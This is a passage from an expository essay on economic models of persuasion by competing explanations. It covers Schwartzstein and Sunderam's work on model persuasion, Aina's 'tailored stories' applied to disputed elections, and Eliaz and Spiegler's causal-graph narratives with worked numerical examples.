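| Adviser's untrue model | 100% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 43% |
| Such years always happen | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The adviser tells Pat that good funds always have such years and that a third of bad ones do. Both probabilities are a third higher than the true ones, but their ratio is still three to one, so Pat correctly concludes that the fund has a 43% chance of being good. The adviser's explanation now fits the data at 46.7%. The broker needs to raise Pat's estimate to 50%, and any model that does so can fit at most 40%, so Pat keeps his money.

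The adviser no longer succeeds once the index seller arrives. "Such years always happen" beats every other row in the table and lowers Pat's belief to 20%. This illustrates the last part of Corollary 2, since 43% stops being an equilibrium belief when a third persuader joins the first two.

For any data, the honest persuader multiplies all the true likelihoods by the same number, chosen so that the largest reaches 100%. For the founder, (1 − θ)²θ³ is largest at θ = 0.6, where it is about 3.5%. The adviser can therefore multiply every likelihood by 29, which raises the fit from 1.7% to 48% without changing the prediction of 57%. An optimistic persuader must now match a fit of 48%, and she does best by spreading the investor's belief evenly over the top 48% of the range. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that this gives a prediction of 76%, instead of 99%.

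The investor is still too optimistic, whereas Pat was not. Pat has only two states, so any more hopeful belief means more movement, but the founder's chance of success can take many values. The correct belief peaks near 60%, and a persuader can apply the same maximum movement to higher values.

In another of their examples, an investor has a long record of past investments that doesn't predict which will do well next. One adviser earns money if the investor picks investments actively, the other if he doesn't. If the second adviser truthfully says that success is unpredictable, the first will win the investor over once the record is long enough, because there is always some pattern to find. The second adviser wins by claiming instead that each past result was inevitable for its own particular reasons. Schwartzstein and Sunderam think something like this may explain why investors ignore unbiased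 advice that would make them money. They also suggest that a climate scientist loses ground by feeling obliged to mention that some short-term variation in temperature is noise.

Bending the truth, as advised, can mislead the listener when more data arrive. Suppose Pat applies the adviser's model to next year as well, and the fund has a low year. He believes that good funds never have low years, so he concludes that this one is certainly bad. But a quarter of good funds do have a low year, and after one high and one low year the correct probability that the fund is good is 20%. Well-meant exaggeration works for a single decision, but an adviser who expects to be consulted again should hesitate.

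It also requires that Pat not know exactly how common high years are. If he knew the figure was 35%, he could immediately reject both the adviser's model and "such years always happen". The broker's best model would then fit the data only as well as the truth does. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that competition is harder to analyse in this case, because the outcome depends heavily on how people choose between explanations that fit equally well.

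### Why competition over facts is different

Competition between persuaders often favours the truth when they compete by revealing facts. If a seller hides a defect, a rival only has to point it out, because buyers know what a defect means. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly found that when lawyers on both sides choose what to investigate, all the facts are revealed.

Their judge then learns who is guilty, convicts those 30% of defendants and acquits the rest. If the lawyers instead compete over what the evidence means, and all of it is open to interpretation, the defence can always say that the evidence would have looked the same whether the defendant was guilty or innocent. The judge still favours acquittal and frees everybody, including the guilty. More evidence doesn't help, because the lawyers can explain that away too.

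Real trials include facts that nobody can reinterpret, such as blood on the defendant's hands at the scene. Schwartzstein and Sunderam count these as part of the prior, so the result applies only to softer evidence, like a weak alibi. They suggest the result may help explain why verdicts depend on who the judge or jurors are, even though everyone sees the same exhibits.

The result also assumes that the jury doesn't update its belief between the two sides' arguments. In the *Online Appendix*, the prosecution speaks first, and the jury's belief after that speech becomes its prior for the next. Suppose the jury starts at 40% guilty and the evidence comes in two halves, each of which had a 50% chance of turning out as it did, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecution can use the first half to raise the probability of guilt to 80%. The defence then starts with a 20% probability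 of innocence and can at most double it to 40%, so the jury convicts at 60%. If both sides had spoken at once, the jury would have acquitted. Schwartzstein and Sunderam admit that splitting the evidence this way is contrived, but the advantage of speaking first seems plausible.

### When people exchange explanations with each other

Explanations can compete even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2024), *Sharing models to interpret data*, the latest version of their work on shared models, applies the same rule to conversation. It assumes that everyone sees the same data and has the same prior and default model. Some people also think of one explanation of their own. Everyone then hears the explanations of the others in their network.

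The 2022 version calls the usual drift back towards the prior "muting". Conversation also "hardens" reactions, because people end up with explanations that fit at least as well as the ones they started with. If everyone talks to everyone and is open to any model, someone will have thought of a reason the event was bound to happen. That explanation spreads to the whole population, and people return to their prior beliefs, convinced that they understand the event perfectly.

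When people talk only to those who reacted as they did, the groups end up with different beliefs. Suppose everyone starts at 50% on whether a policy would work. After a dramatic event, people split into three groups that talk only among themselves: those at 75% or above, those at 25% or below, and those in between. The first group settles at 75%, the second at 25% and the third at 50%, which in each case is the belief in the group closest to the prior. Someone who first jumped to 90% becomes more moderate but also harder to persuade, because the best explanation for 75% has a fit of 67%, compared with 56% for the best explanation for 90%.

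This may explain why disagreement can last even when people know the other side's views. Hearing one argument from outside the group often changes nothing, because the group has already selected one that fits better. People are more likely to change their minds after hearing the full range of arguments for another view, especially if they hear them before their own group has discussed the matter.

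So a manager who wants staff to agree should let everybody talk, though they will probably agree that there is nothing to learn. A manager who wants change should instead let staff hear every argument for it and keep the moderates quiet, because people who say that nothing much has happened are a bigger threat than people who argue for the opposite change.

As with competing persuaders, beliefs return to the prior less reliably when people consider only a few kinds of explanation. In one example, venture capitalists discuss a record of 14 startups, half of which succeeded. The optimists conclude that only inexperienced teams fail, and predict a 58% success rate. The pessimists conclude that only the most profitable startups do well, and predict 42%. A third group decides that each startup had a unique feature that determined its outcome, an explanation that fits the data perfectly and leaves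 their prediction at 50%. Here conversation makes the optimists more optimistic than they were before, although simulations suggest that it usually moves beliefs back toward the prior.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite some evidence that beliefs drift back. After mass shootings, Twitter users who oppose gun control become more open to it, then return to their old views over the following weeks. On StockTwits, a social network for investors, optimists about a company become less optimistic after disappointing earnings but soon recover, and pessimists do the reverse after good news. They argue that wishful thinking would have prevented the first reaction. That seems right, but people may also drift back because they stop thinking about the news, and we can't tell from the pattern alone whether the cause is this or people exchanging explanations.

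Ederer (2024), in *Discussion of "Sharing Models to Interpret Data"*, objects that conversation in this theory seems to make things strictly worse. The more explanations people hear, the less they learn from the data, so it is unclear how they would discover the truth. "Strictly" is too strong, since returning to the prior helps anyone whose first reaction was too extreme. Ederer's other objection, that the theory has each member of a large group hear and evaluate thousands of explanations, is harder to answer. People who hear only a handful may never come across the one that makes the event look inevitable.

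## A disputed election: stories supplied before the result is known

The brokers, founders and lawyers in the earlier examples already knew the facts when they spoke, so they could fit their stories to them. A politician who calls an election rigged only after losing it will probably arouse some suspicion. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) studies a persuader who speaks before anyone knows the result. He cannot know which story will suit the outcome, but he can tell several and let people adopt whichever fits best once the result is known.

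In the main example, Bob is running for president. The state is whether he is the legitimate winner, and the data are the result that officials announce. A voter recognises him as president if, after the announcement, she thinks it more than 50% likely that he won. She has heard two models. The official one is that counting mistakes are very rare. The other, from Bob's party, is that officials will hide his victory if he wins and count at random if he loses.

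| Story | Chance officials announce a win if Bob really won | Chance they announce a win if he really lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fair count | 99% | 1% |
| Rigged count | 1% | 50% |

Suppose the voter starts out 70% confident that Bob will be the legitimate winner. She has no default model of her own and adopts whichever story fits the announcement better:

| Announcement | Fit of the fair count | Fit of the rigged count | Belief that Bob really won |
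|---|---|---|---|
| Bob won | 69.6% | 15.7% | 99.6% |
| Bob lost | 30.4% | 84.3% | 82.2% |

She recognises Bob as the winner whatever officials announce. If they announce that he won, she trusts the count. If they announce that he lost, she decides that they rigged it and treats the announced loss as evidence that he won.

### Why beliefs should average to the prior

Aina calls the pair of beliefs in the last column a vector of posteriors, which is a list with one belief for each possible result. Both beliefs are above the 70% the voter started with, which would be impossible if the voter used a single model for both results.

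A voter who had heard only the fair-count story would be 99.6% confident after an announced win and 2.3% confident after an announced loss. She expects a win to be announced with probability 69.6%, and the average of the two beliefs, weighted by the chance of each announcement, is exactly 70%. This is true of any model, because

$$\sum_{\text{results}} P(\text{result}) \times P(\text{Bob won} \mid \text{result}) = P(\text{Bob won})$$

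Each term on the left is the probability that Bob won *and* that officials announce a particular result. Summed over all results, the terms give the probability that he won. So if a voter knows she will be more confident tomorrow that he won, whatever officials announce, she should be more confident today.

The sum is valid only if every term comes from the same model. The voter who has heard both stories uses one to form her belief after a win and the other to form her belief after a loss. The stories she adopts have fits of 69.6% and 84.3%, which add up to 154%, as if she had expected both results.

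A more careful voter might have given the two stories equal weight beforehand and applied Bayes' rule to everything. Her belief would rise to 82% after a win and fall to 61% after a loss. She would still recognise Bob at 61%, but the loss would at least count against him.

People may also supply such stories to themselves. Aina describes a student who treats good grades as a measure of ability and bad grades as luck, and shows how this double standard can help her. Suppose she is 70% sure that she is able, and her grades are right about this 75% of the time, so a bad one should lower her confidence to 44%. She faces an unpleasant task that will pay off later if she is able. In advance, she wants to do it if her confidence is above 40%, but when the time comes she gives the effort more weight and needs 51%. After a bad grade, she would therefore give up on a task she had wanted herself to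 do. If she leaves the meaning of bad grades open, she can put this one down to luck and stay confident enough to do the task.

### How far the stories can push

Contradictory stories can't produce just any beliefs. According to Aina's main theorem, a persuader can induce a vector of posteriors if and only if the harmonic mean of the movements, taken across the possible results, is no greater than the number of results. The harmonic mean is the number of results divided by the sum of 1/movement, so the condition reduces to

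$$\sum_{\text{results}} \frac{1}{\text{Movement}} \geq 1$$

The proof in the paper also uses this version. As the fund example showed, the best-fitting model that leads to a given belief has a fit of 1/movement. The theorem therefore requires these best fits to add up to at least 100%.

This condition is necessary because the probabilities that a story gives to the possible results add up to 100%. In the story intended for an announced win, the probability of a win cannot exceed the maximum fit for the belief that the story has to produce. Its probability of a loss cannot exceed the one given by the story intended for a loss, or the voter would adopt the wrong story after a loss. That second story's fit also has a maximum, so the maximums must add up to at least 100%.

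The condition is also sufficient. The persuader makes each story fit its own result as closely as possible. This leaves the story as little probability as possible for the other results, so it competes less with the stories meant for them. Aina calls this approach "maximal overfitting".

A hypothetical voter has a prior of 60%, and two announcements are possible. The table shows what Bob, or an opponent who wants her to think he lost, could make her believe.

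| Belief after an announced win | Belief after an announced loss | Sum of 1/movement | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | Yes |
| 0% | 0% | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | No |
| 20% | 20% | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Just |
| 33% | 0% | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 | Just |

Bob can make the voter certain that he won, whatever officials announce, by telling her in advance both that announcements are always right and that they are always wrong. She believes whichever story better fits the announcement. She starts out thinking there is a 60% chance that Bob won, so an announced win has a 60% probability under the "always right" story and 40% under the "always wrong" story. For an announced loss, these probabilities are reversed, so she believes the announcement is wrong. Bob's opponent can persuade her less because she finds it harder to believe that Bob lost. The opponent can lower her belief that Bob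 won to 20% after either announcement, or make her certain that he lost after an announced loss but lower her belief only to 33% after an announced win.

A voter with a 50-50 prior can be made certain that Bob won, or that he lost, whichever result is announced. Even certainty only doubles the probability of a state, so every belief has a maximum fit of at least 50%, and the maximum fits for two results always add up to at least 100%. More generally, a persuader can induce any beliefs if and only if the least likely state has a prior of at least 1 divided by the number of possible results. More possible results therefore make people easier to manipulate. If officials could also declare a tie, Bob's opponent could make the 60% voter certain that Bob had lost whichever of the three results was announced, since three maximum fits of 40% add up to 120%.

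Aina shows that the extra result can be one that never occurs. If the receiver is persuaded to expect it, every vector of posteriors becomes possible for the real results. For example, if voters wrongly think a court might annul the election, each story can assign its spare probability to an annulment. Since no annulment will happen, that probability never affects which story voters believe.

A persuader who knows the result needs only one story, and if the receiver has no default model, that story can lead to any belief. Speaking early therefore has a cost, which Aina illustrates with a financial adviser who doesn't know whether a client's past experience of the stock market was good or bad. The client puts a share of her money on a rising market equal to her belief that it will rise, and the adviser earns commission on that share. With a client who starts at 70%, he can say both that success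 continues and that what goes down must come up, and she will always invest everything. With a client who starts at 30%, the same pair of stories would make her certain of a fall. The best he can do is 100% after one kind of experience and 43% after the other. He thinks bad experiences slightly more common, so he aims the 100% at those clients and expects 74% of the full commission. Knowing each client's history would be worth the other 26% to him. (The paper prints 74% as the value of knowing, but that is what he earns without it.)

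### What a default model prevents

The limits become tighter once the voter has a default model, her own way of reading the result. For each result, 1/movement must then be at least as large as the fit of that model. This is Schwartzstein and Sunderam's limit applied to one result at a time, so a persuader who speaks early can achieve exactly as much as one who waits, though he may need different stories. With three or more possible results, the stories that would work best after the result is known can interfere with each other when people hear them all beforehand.

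If a voter thinks Bob has only a 30% chance and has no default story, Bob can use milder stories than the ones his party spread and raise her belief to 60% whichever result is announced. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who faced a judge with the same prior and much the same threshold, could win only 60% of the time by choosing what to investigate. But if the voter believes by default in the fair count, an announced loss has a fit of 69.6%, and Bob can then raise her belief to no more than 0.3/0.696, or 43%, which is too low to win her over.

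The same default doesn't protect the voter who started at 70%. She didn't expect a loss, so the default's fit is only 30.4%, and the formula puts no limit on how sure she can become that Bob won. Trust in the count therefore protects voters who expected the announced result, but not the surprised voters who need protecting.

Aina also considers receivers who average the models, lean only partly towards the one that fits best, or react too weakly to the news. Their beliefs stay within the theorem's limit for a receiver without a default, but can exceed the tighter limit that a default imposes, as Pat's did under averaging.

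### The same stories, opposite conclusions

Bob's party would regret telling its rigged-count story to the 30% voter, because her confidence in Bob falls below 1% whether he is declared the winner or the loser. If he is declared the winner, that story fits the result better (35.3%) than the fair-count story does (30.4%), so she concludes that officials rigged the election in his favour. If he is declared the loser, the fair-count story fits slightly better and she believes it.

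For this pair of stories, the threshold is a prior of one third. Aina proves that, with two states and two results, such a threshold exists for any two models under which each result supports opposite states. People whose prior is above the threshold become more confident whichever result occurs, and people whose prior is below it become less confident. Confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting new evidence as support for what one already thinks, follows here from the rule that people adopt the story that fits best. Aina doesn't need to assume separately that they are biased.

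Aina uses the 2020 American presidential election as evidence. Before the election, Donald Trump repeatedly said that postal voting would be used to cheat. In late October, 85% of Republicans expected Trump to win and 73% of Democrats expected Joe Biden to win. About half of voters were confident that their own vote would be counted accurately, with a gap of 10.9 percentage points between the parties. After the result, the overall figure had hardly changed, but the gap had grown to 51.7 points. Republicans were also much less confident in their own state's count where Trump had narrowly lost than where he had narrowly won.

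This is what the theory predicts for Republicans, but as Aina says, the evidence is only suggestive. Supporters of the losing side distrust the count after most elections, though the gap in 2020 was unusually wide, and wishful thinking would produce the same pattern. Democrats are harder to explain. If they had taken both stories seriously, those in states that Trump narrowly won should have suspected fraud, yet they were about as confident in the count as Democrats in states he narrowly lost. Aina suggests that Democrats dismissed the fraud stories because they came from the right. That is plausible, but it means that something other than fit determined which stories they would consider.

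A shared default model doesn't prevent polarisation either. In another of Aina's examples, everybody begins by trusting scientists, whose findings on whether smoking causes cancer are right 99% of the time. A tobacco lobby then claims that studies detect a real danger only half the time, and report a danger that doesn't exist 70% of the time because scientists are looking for one. The beliefs below follow from those figures.

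| Prior that smoking is harmful | New finding | Belief without the lobby | Belief with the lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Harmful | 98% | 23% |
| 30% | Harmless | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 70% | Harmful | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 70% | Harmless | 2% | 80% |

If research finds that smoking is harmful, the lobby's story keeps doubters unconvinced, and the lobby loses no support among everyone else. The story would backfire only if research found that smoking is not harmful, because people who already thought it dangerous would use the lobby's argument to dismiss that finding. A company that knows its product is harmful has little reason to worry about that outcome.

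### One public pitch or two private ones

Bob's story failed with the sceptics because they heard the same thing as his supporters. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a persuader can have this problem even when the result is already known. They give the broker from the fund example a second client, Oscar. Pat still has a prior of 20% and the same default model. Oscar has a prior of 40%, but he thinks 64% of funds have high years whether they are good or bad, so returns are no guide to quality. Both clients will invest once their belief that the fund is good reaches 50%.

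As before, the broker does best to say that good funds always have high years and to adjust the share of bad funds that he says have them too. For Pat, the share must be between 18.75% and 25%, because a lower share makes the story fit worse than his default and a higher one doesn't persuade him to buy. For Oscar, it must be between 40% and 67%, because his default fits so well that he will accept only a story in which high years are common. The broker can make both sales in two private conversations, but not with a single pitch, because the ranges don't overlap.

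She can't solve this problem by offering both pitches in public and letting the clients choose. Pat thinks most funds are bad, so he finds the pitch meant for Oscar, that bad funds often have high years, the better explanation. He then puts the probability that the fund is good at 38%, lower than if she had said nothing. If Pat's prior had been 25%, he would have invested had she said nothing, but would have decided against it after overhearing Oscar's pitch.

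If two clients share either a prior or a default model, and the broker could persuade each of them separately, then one public message will persuade both. A public message can fail to do this only when the clients differ in both respects. Private messages are then worth paying for, provided the clients don't share them with each other.

### Receivers who ask for more than fit

If a voter insisted on the same story whatever the result, her confidence in Bob could not rise in both cases. Ispano finds that insisting on one story is not always good for her.

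In Ispano's version, the receiver knows how often each kind of news occurs and accepts any single story that matches those frequencies. Suppose an investor has a prior of 40% that a fund is good, and that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high years, so 55% of years are low. An adviser who wants her to invest must give his story before the year is over. He can't make both results look good, so he picks the more frequent one and tells her that a low year is a sign of a good fund. She then invests after low years but not after high ones, and makes the right decision 25% of the time. She would have been right 75% of the time without him, and 40% of the time if he could have chosen his story after seeing the result, because she would always have invested.

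Ispano accepts that such a story may be too strange for anyone to believe, and suggests that people might reject models that turn plainly good news into bad. This investor would then buy only after high years, which is correct. Except in cases like this one, requiring a single story leaves the receiver no worse off and sometimes helps her.

Suspicion of the persuader's motives has mixed effects too. Bauch and Förster (2024), in *Strategic communication of narratives*, treat narratives as cheap talk and find that a persuader is less able to divert a receiver who understands his incentives, but that the receiver is sometimes better off not understanding them. In cheap talk generally, a wary listener gets vaguer reports, and this loss of useful advice may be part of the reason.

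Receivers may also care about something other than fit. In *A Criterion of Model Decisiveness*, Yang (2023) proposes that people want a model that tells them clearly what to do. Within limits, this preference draws them to extreme models and makes them overconfident in their conclusions. It could also reverse the outcome for Bob. After an announced loss, his supporter's belief that he won rises from 70% to 82% under the rigged-count story and falls to 2% under the fair count. If clear guidance means a belief close to certainty, she would accept that he lost. The same preference would hurt Pat, whose only reason for rejecting the claim that high returns prove a fund is good was its poor fit.

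## Sanctions on a hostile regime: causal graphs that misread true correlations

Pat had only one year of returns to go on, and the founder's investor had only five startups. In their theory of political argument, Eliaz and Spiegler assume the public has a record long enough to rule out luck, and study how people can still reach false conclusions by combining true frequencies incorrectly.

Their main example is a debate about a hostile foreign government. The public wants the regime to fall and has to choose between a hawkish policy, such as sanctions, and a dovish one. In truth the choice makes no difference, because the regime falls half the time under either policy. Nationalism in the rival country is strong when the policy is hawkish and the regime survives, and weak otherwise. If governments have been hawkish half the time, 100 past cases look like this:

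| Policy | Nationalism | Regime | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | Weak | Falls | 25 |
| Hawkish | Strong | Survives | 25 |
| Dovish | Weak | Falls | 25 |
| Dovish | Weak | Survives | 25 |

The regime fell in 25 of 50 cases under each policy, but the public in Eliaz and Spiegler's model doesn't compare the policies directly. People hear a story about the role of nationalism and look only at the correlations in that story.

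### From a causal graph to a belief

To turn a causal graph into a belief, take each variable in turn and look up how often it has each value, given its direct causes in the graph. Then multiply the results. This is the factorisation formula:

$$p_G(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid \text{direct causes of } x_i \text{ in } G)$$

Every term on the right is a true frequency from the record. The left side is the belief of someone who accepts graph *G*.

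Ambuehl and colleagues derive the formula from the chain rule of probability, which is true of any variables in any order. For the sanctions example, the chain rule is

$$P(\text{policy}) \times P(\text{nationalism} \mid \text{policy}) \times P(\text{regime} \mid \text{policy, nationalism})$$

A graph shortens this product by dropping a variable from a term wherever an arrow is missing. The shortened product is still correct if the dropped variable is irrelevant once the direct causes are known. Otherwise it is wrong, even though each term is correct.

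In the doves' story, hawkish policy stirs up nationalism, which keeps the regime in power. The graph is policy → nationalism → regime change, and Eliaz and Spiegler call it a lever narrative because policy affects the outcome through another variable. The last term of the product becomes P(regime | nationalism), which does not condition on policy.

According to the record, nationalism was weak in half of the hawkish cases and all of the dovish ones. The regime fell in 50 of the 75 cases with weak nationalism and in none of the 25 with strong nationalism. Someone who accepts the doves' graph therefore calculates:

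$$P(\text{falls} \mid \text{hawkish}) = \tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 33\%$$

$$P(\text{falls} \mid \text{dovish}) = 1 \times \tfrac23 = 67\%$$

The error comes from the two-thirds figure, which averages the hawkish and dovish cases together. When nationalism was weak, the regime fell in all of the hawkish cases but only half of the dovish ones.

The hawks treat nationalism as an outside circumstance. When it happens to be weak, they say, tough sanctions can finish the regime off. Their graph is policy → regime change ← nationalism, an opportunity narrative. This time the policy is missing from the nationalism term, so someone who accepts the graph uses the overall frequency of weak nationalism, 75%, under both policies. The regime always fell when policy was hawkish and nationalism weak, and never when policy was hawkish and nationalism strong:

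$$P(\text{falls} \mid \text{hawkish}) = \tfrac34 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 0 = 75\%$$

This is too high because nationalism was weak in only half of the hawkish cases, not three quarters.

For dovish policy, the calculation needs a frequency that the record doesn't contain, since no dovish case had strong nationalism. Eliaz and Spiegler assume that there are a few exceptions, too rare to affect anything else, and calculate as if the regime survived in all of them:

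$$P(\text{falls} \mid \text{dovish}) = \tfrac34 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \times 0 = 37.5\%$$

Even if the regime had fallen in all those exceptions, the answer would be 62.5%. That is below 75%, so the hawks' story would still favour their policy.

### Why both stories survive

Eliaz and Spiegler's public chooses by hope. Economists call the pleasure of expecting a good outcome anticipatory utility. Let *d* be the proposed share of hawkish policy. The public maximises

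$$d \cdot p_G(\text{falls} \mid \text{hawkish}) + (1-d) \cdot p_G(\text{falls} \mid \text{dovish}) - k\left(d-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

The last term represents people's dislike of departing from the policy they would like for its own sake, here an even mix of hawkish and dovish. A larger *k* means a stronger dislike. If they knew the policy had no effect on the regime, they would choose the even mix.

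How much hope a story offers depends on what governments have done in the past:

| Share of past policy that was hawkish | Hawks' story: chance of regime change under hawkish policy | Doves' story: chance of regime change under dovish policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 53% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% |
| 59% | 71% | 71% |
| 90% | 55% | 91% |

Each story becomes less attractive as its own policy spreads. Strong nationalism appears only under hawkish policy, so when hawks rarely govern, nationalism is nearly always weak and the opportunity they describe seems always present. As hawks govern more, the record includes more cases of strong nationalism, so the opportunity seems rarer. The doves' story is more attractive after a long period of hawkish policy, when weak nationalism is found mostly where the regime fell and therefore looks like the cause. When doves nearly always govern, nationalism is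 weak almost everywhere but regimes still fall only half the time, so weak nationalism doesn't look very useful.

The stories are equally hopeful when about 59% of past policy was hawkish (exactly 2 − √2). If *k* is 1, the public alternates between the hawks' story, with a policy that is 68% hawkish, and the doves' story, with one that is 32% hawkish. It follows the hawks about 74% of the time, which keeps the average at 59%. Eliaz and Spiegler prefer to read this as the public switching between stories over time, but the same result could describe two camps side by side. Either way, people disagree about policy although they want the same thing and have access to the same record.

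Coexistence also requires that people don't care too much about the even mix. If *k* is above about 2.06, the two policies are so close together that no mixture of them averages 59%, and the hawks' story prevails alone. The 2018 draft leaves out this condition. (It also swaps the symbols for the two policies when it states the result, though the proof has them the right way round.)

### Stories that misdescribe the present

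People could notice a flaw in the hawks' story without understanding causal graphs. With policy evenly split, the story implies that regimes fall in 56% of cases, the average of 75% and 37.5%, but the record shows 50%. The doves' figures of 33% and 67% average 50%, so their story gives the correct overall rate under governments' existing mix of policies, even though it is wrong about each policy.

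Eliaz and Spiegler think that people are less likely to believe a story that misdescribes the status quo, and they examine what happens if the public rejects such stories. A graph always passes this test if it is "perfect", which means that an arrow joins any two variables that both cause a third. Spiegler proves in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* that only perfect graphs give correct averages whatever the data. The hawks' graph has no arrow between policy and nationalism, so it isn't perfect.

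Without the hawks' story, the public chooses only between the doves' story and the truth. If *k* is 1, policy is an even mix half the time and 34% hawkish, under the doves, the other half. Requiring accuracy about the present therefore shifts average policy from 59% hawkish to 42%, which is hardly any closer to the 50% people would choose if they knew the truth.

The hawks can recover with a lever of their own. If economic hardship occurs whenever sanctions are in force or the regime falls, the graph sanctions → hardship → regime change mirrors the doves' story, and the same arithmetic gives a 67% chance of regime change under hawkish policy and 33% under dovish. Eliaz and Spiegler prove that when both sides have such stories, and all the stories are accurate about the status quo, the public always ends up with exactly two policies, one on each side of its ideal. The proof works for any source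 of false beliefs that meets those conditions, so the polarisation does not depend on causal graphs.

In the original example, each side also cites evidence that refutes the other. The doves assume that policy doesn't matter once nationalism is known, but in the hawks' figures, when nationalism was weak, the regime fell in all of the hawkish cases and only half of the dovish ones. The hawks assume that nationalism is unrelated to policy, but in the doves' figures, it was strong in half of the hawkish cases and none of the dovish ones. Someone who listened to both could conclude that neither is reliable and compare the policies directly. Eliaz and Spiegler think it would be equally natural to decide that every story is wrong and keep the most hopeful one. The two sides also stop contradicting each other if they talk about different variables, as they do when the hawks switch to economic hardship.

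A receiver who judged by fit would reject both stories if the record were long enough. The doves' graph implies that in about 8 cases out of 100, policy was hawkish, nationalism was weak and the regime survived, but this combination never occurred. A long record protects people who choose the best-fitting explanation much more than people who choose the most hopeful one. It protects the first group if the true explanation is among those they compare and the persuader's story is a graph fitted to the whole record.

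### How large a false correlation can be

The doves were lucky that nationalism fit their argument. A persuader with a large database can search for a suitable variable. Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2020), in *Cheating with Models*, calculate how strong a correlation an analyst can create this way with true data and a wrong graph. They require the estimated model to get the average and spread of each individual variable right, since even an untrained audience might check those.

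In their example, a drug company wants to show that a new drug improves ten-year survival. Survival data won't be available for ten years, but the company can run a short trial to see how the drug affects a blood marker, and use old records to see how the marker is related to survival. It then proposes the chain drug → marker → survival. If the variables are normally distributed, the implied correlation between drug and survival is the product of the two measured correlations.

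Suppose the drug and survival are in fact uncorrelated. The squares of the marker's correlations with them can then add up to at most 1, so the marker cannot be closely related to both. The false correlation is the product of these two correlations, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both are about 0.71. To reach this limit, the company needs a marker that reflects the drug and survival equally and nothing else.

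Longer chains allow more. If the true correlation is *r* and the model has *n* variables, including the two of interest, the largest correlation the analyst can produce is

$$\left(\cos\frac{\arccos r}{n-1}\right)^{n-1}$$

The formula has a geometric interpretation in which variables are arrows and the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Uncorrelated variables are therefore at right angles. One well-chosen intermediate variable divides the right angle into two steps of 45 degrees, and the product of the two cosines is 0.5. Two intermediate variables make three steps of 30 degrees and raise the maximum product to 0.65, and three variables raise it to 0.73. With enough steps, the product comes as close to 1 as the analyst likes, whatever the true correlation.

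With one intermediate variable, the formula reduces to (1 + *r*)/2, which is halfway between the true correlation and a perfect one. An analyst could present a true correlation of −0.5 as +0.25. In the sanctions example, the doves' graph makes a zero correlation between hawkish policy and regime change appear to be −0.33.

Eliaz and colleagues tried this on a World Health Organization database with hundreds of variables for each country. The correlation between urban population and deaths from liver cancer is 0.05. Using coal consumption as the intermediate variable raises the estimate to 0.43, and the theoretical maximum is 0.525. The resulting story, that cities burn coal and coal causes cancer, sounds plausible.

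Letting a computer choose the graph would not necessarily prevent the deception. If the analyst has picked the ideal intermediate variables, a standard algorithm that looks for simple graphs will choose the misleading chain by itself. The best defence is to check the correlation of interest directly. This takes a moment in the WHO database but ten years for the drug.

### Populists who learn from their opponents' success

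The public in the sanctions example switches stories whenever another becomes more hopeful. Levy, Razin and Young (2021), in *Misspecified Politics and the Recurrence of Populism*, study two groups that never switch and that both want less crime. One group correctly thinks that policing and social programmes both reduce crime, while the other thinks that only policing does. Each group uses ordinary regression on the same history to estimate the effects of the policies it believes in.

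Suppose a unit of policing and a unit of social programmes each reduce crime by 1. In this model, a government gets more in total by splitting its budget: it can afford one unit of policing alone or 0.71 units of each. The group with the correct view splits the budget and reduces crime by 1.41. The police-only group attributes the whole reduction to the 0.71 units of policing, so it concludes that a unit of policing reduces crime by 2 and expects to do far better by spending the whole budget on the police.

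Levy and colleagues assume that the group that believes it has more at stake turns out in greater numbers and wins the election. The police-only group eventually takes power, reduces crime by only 1, and gradually lowers its estimate. Its supporters then lose enthusiasm and the other group returns to office, where its success starts to inflate the police-only group's estimate again, so neither group can hold power forever. With these figures, the police-only group's estimate settles near 1.41, which is 41% too high, and it governs about 41% of the time. The more important the policies it ignores, the more extreme its beliefs become and the less time it spends in office.

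Levy and colleagues cite research on American attitudes to crime as evidence. Public support for toughness on crime and the growth of incarceration both fell from 1950 to 1970, rose until the mid-1990s and then fell again, even after allowing for crime rates. This pattern fits the theory, but two reversals are weak evidence for a perpetual cycle.

The assumption that the police-only group never reconsiders is also strong. Levy and colleagues defend it by saying that people may have no data on policies they consider irrelevant. But in their own account, this group sees its opponents spend money on social programmes and dismisses the spending as waste or corruption. The group could therefore notice that crime falls further when that spending is higher.

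### Taking credit for someone else's policy

Political stories also have to get supporters to act. In Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler (2024), *False Narratives and Political Mobilization*, a platform consists of a policy, a coalition of social groups and a story about what causes good outcomes. Its support is the coalition's enthusiasm for the policy multiplied by the chance of a good outcome according to the story. The platform with the most support takes power.

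Suppose that public services are good when taxes are high and bad when taxes are low. Two parties compete, and supporters of both would rather pay less tax. The enthusiasm figures in the table are illustrative, and the shares of time follow from the theory.

| Policy | Party in power | Story | Chance of good services, according to the story | Enthusiasm | Support | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
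| High taxes | A | High taxes pay for good services | 100% | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Low taxes | B | Outside forces decide | 50% | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| Low taxes | A | Services are good when A governs | 67% | 3 | 2 | 25% |

Party B's supporters look at how often services have been good overall and conclude that taxes don't affect services. Party A's false story relies on a real correlation, since services have been good two thirds of the time it has governed. But they were good because it raised taxes in those years, and now it asks for credit while keeping taxes low.

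Both false stories depend on the periods of high taxation. If low taxes last too long, services are bad more often, the false stories lose their appeal, and the honest platform wins again. If everybody believed the true story, taxes would always be high.

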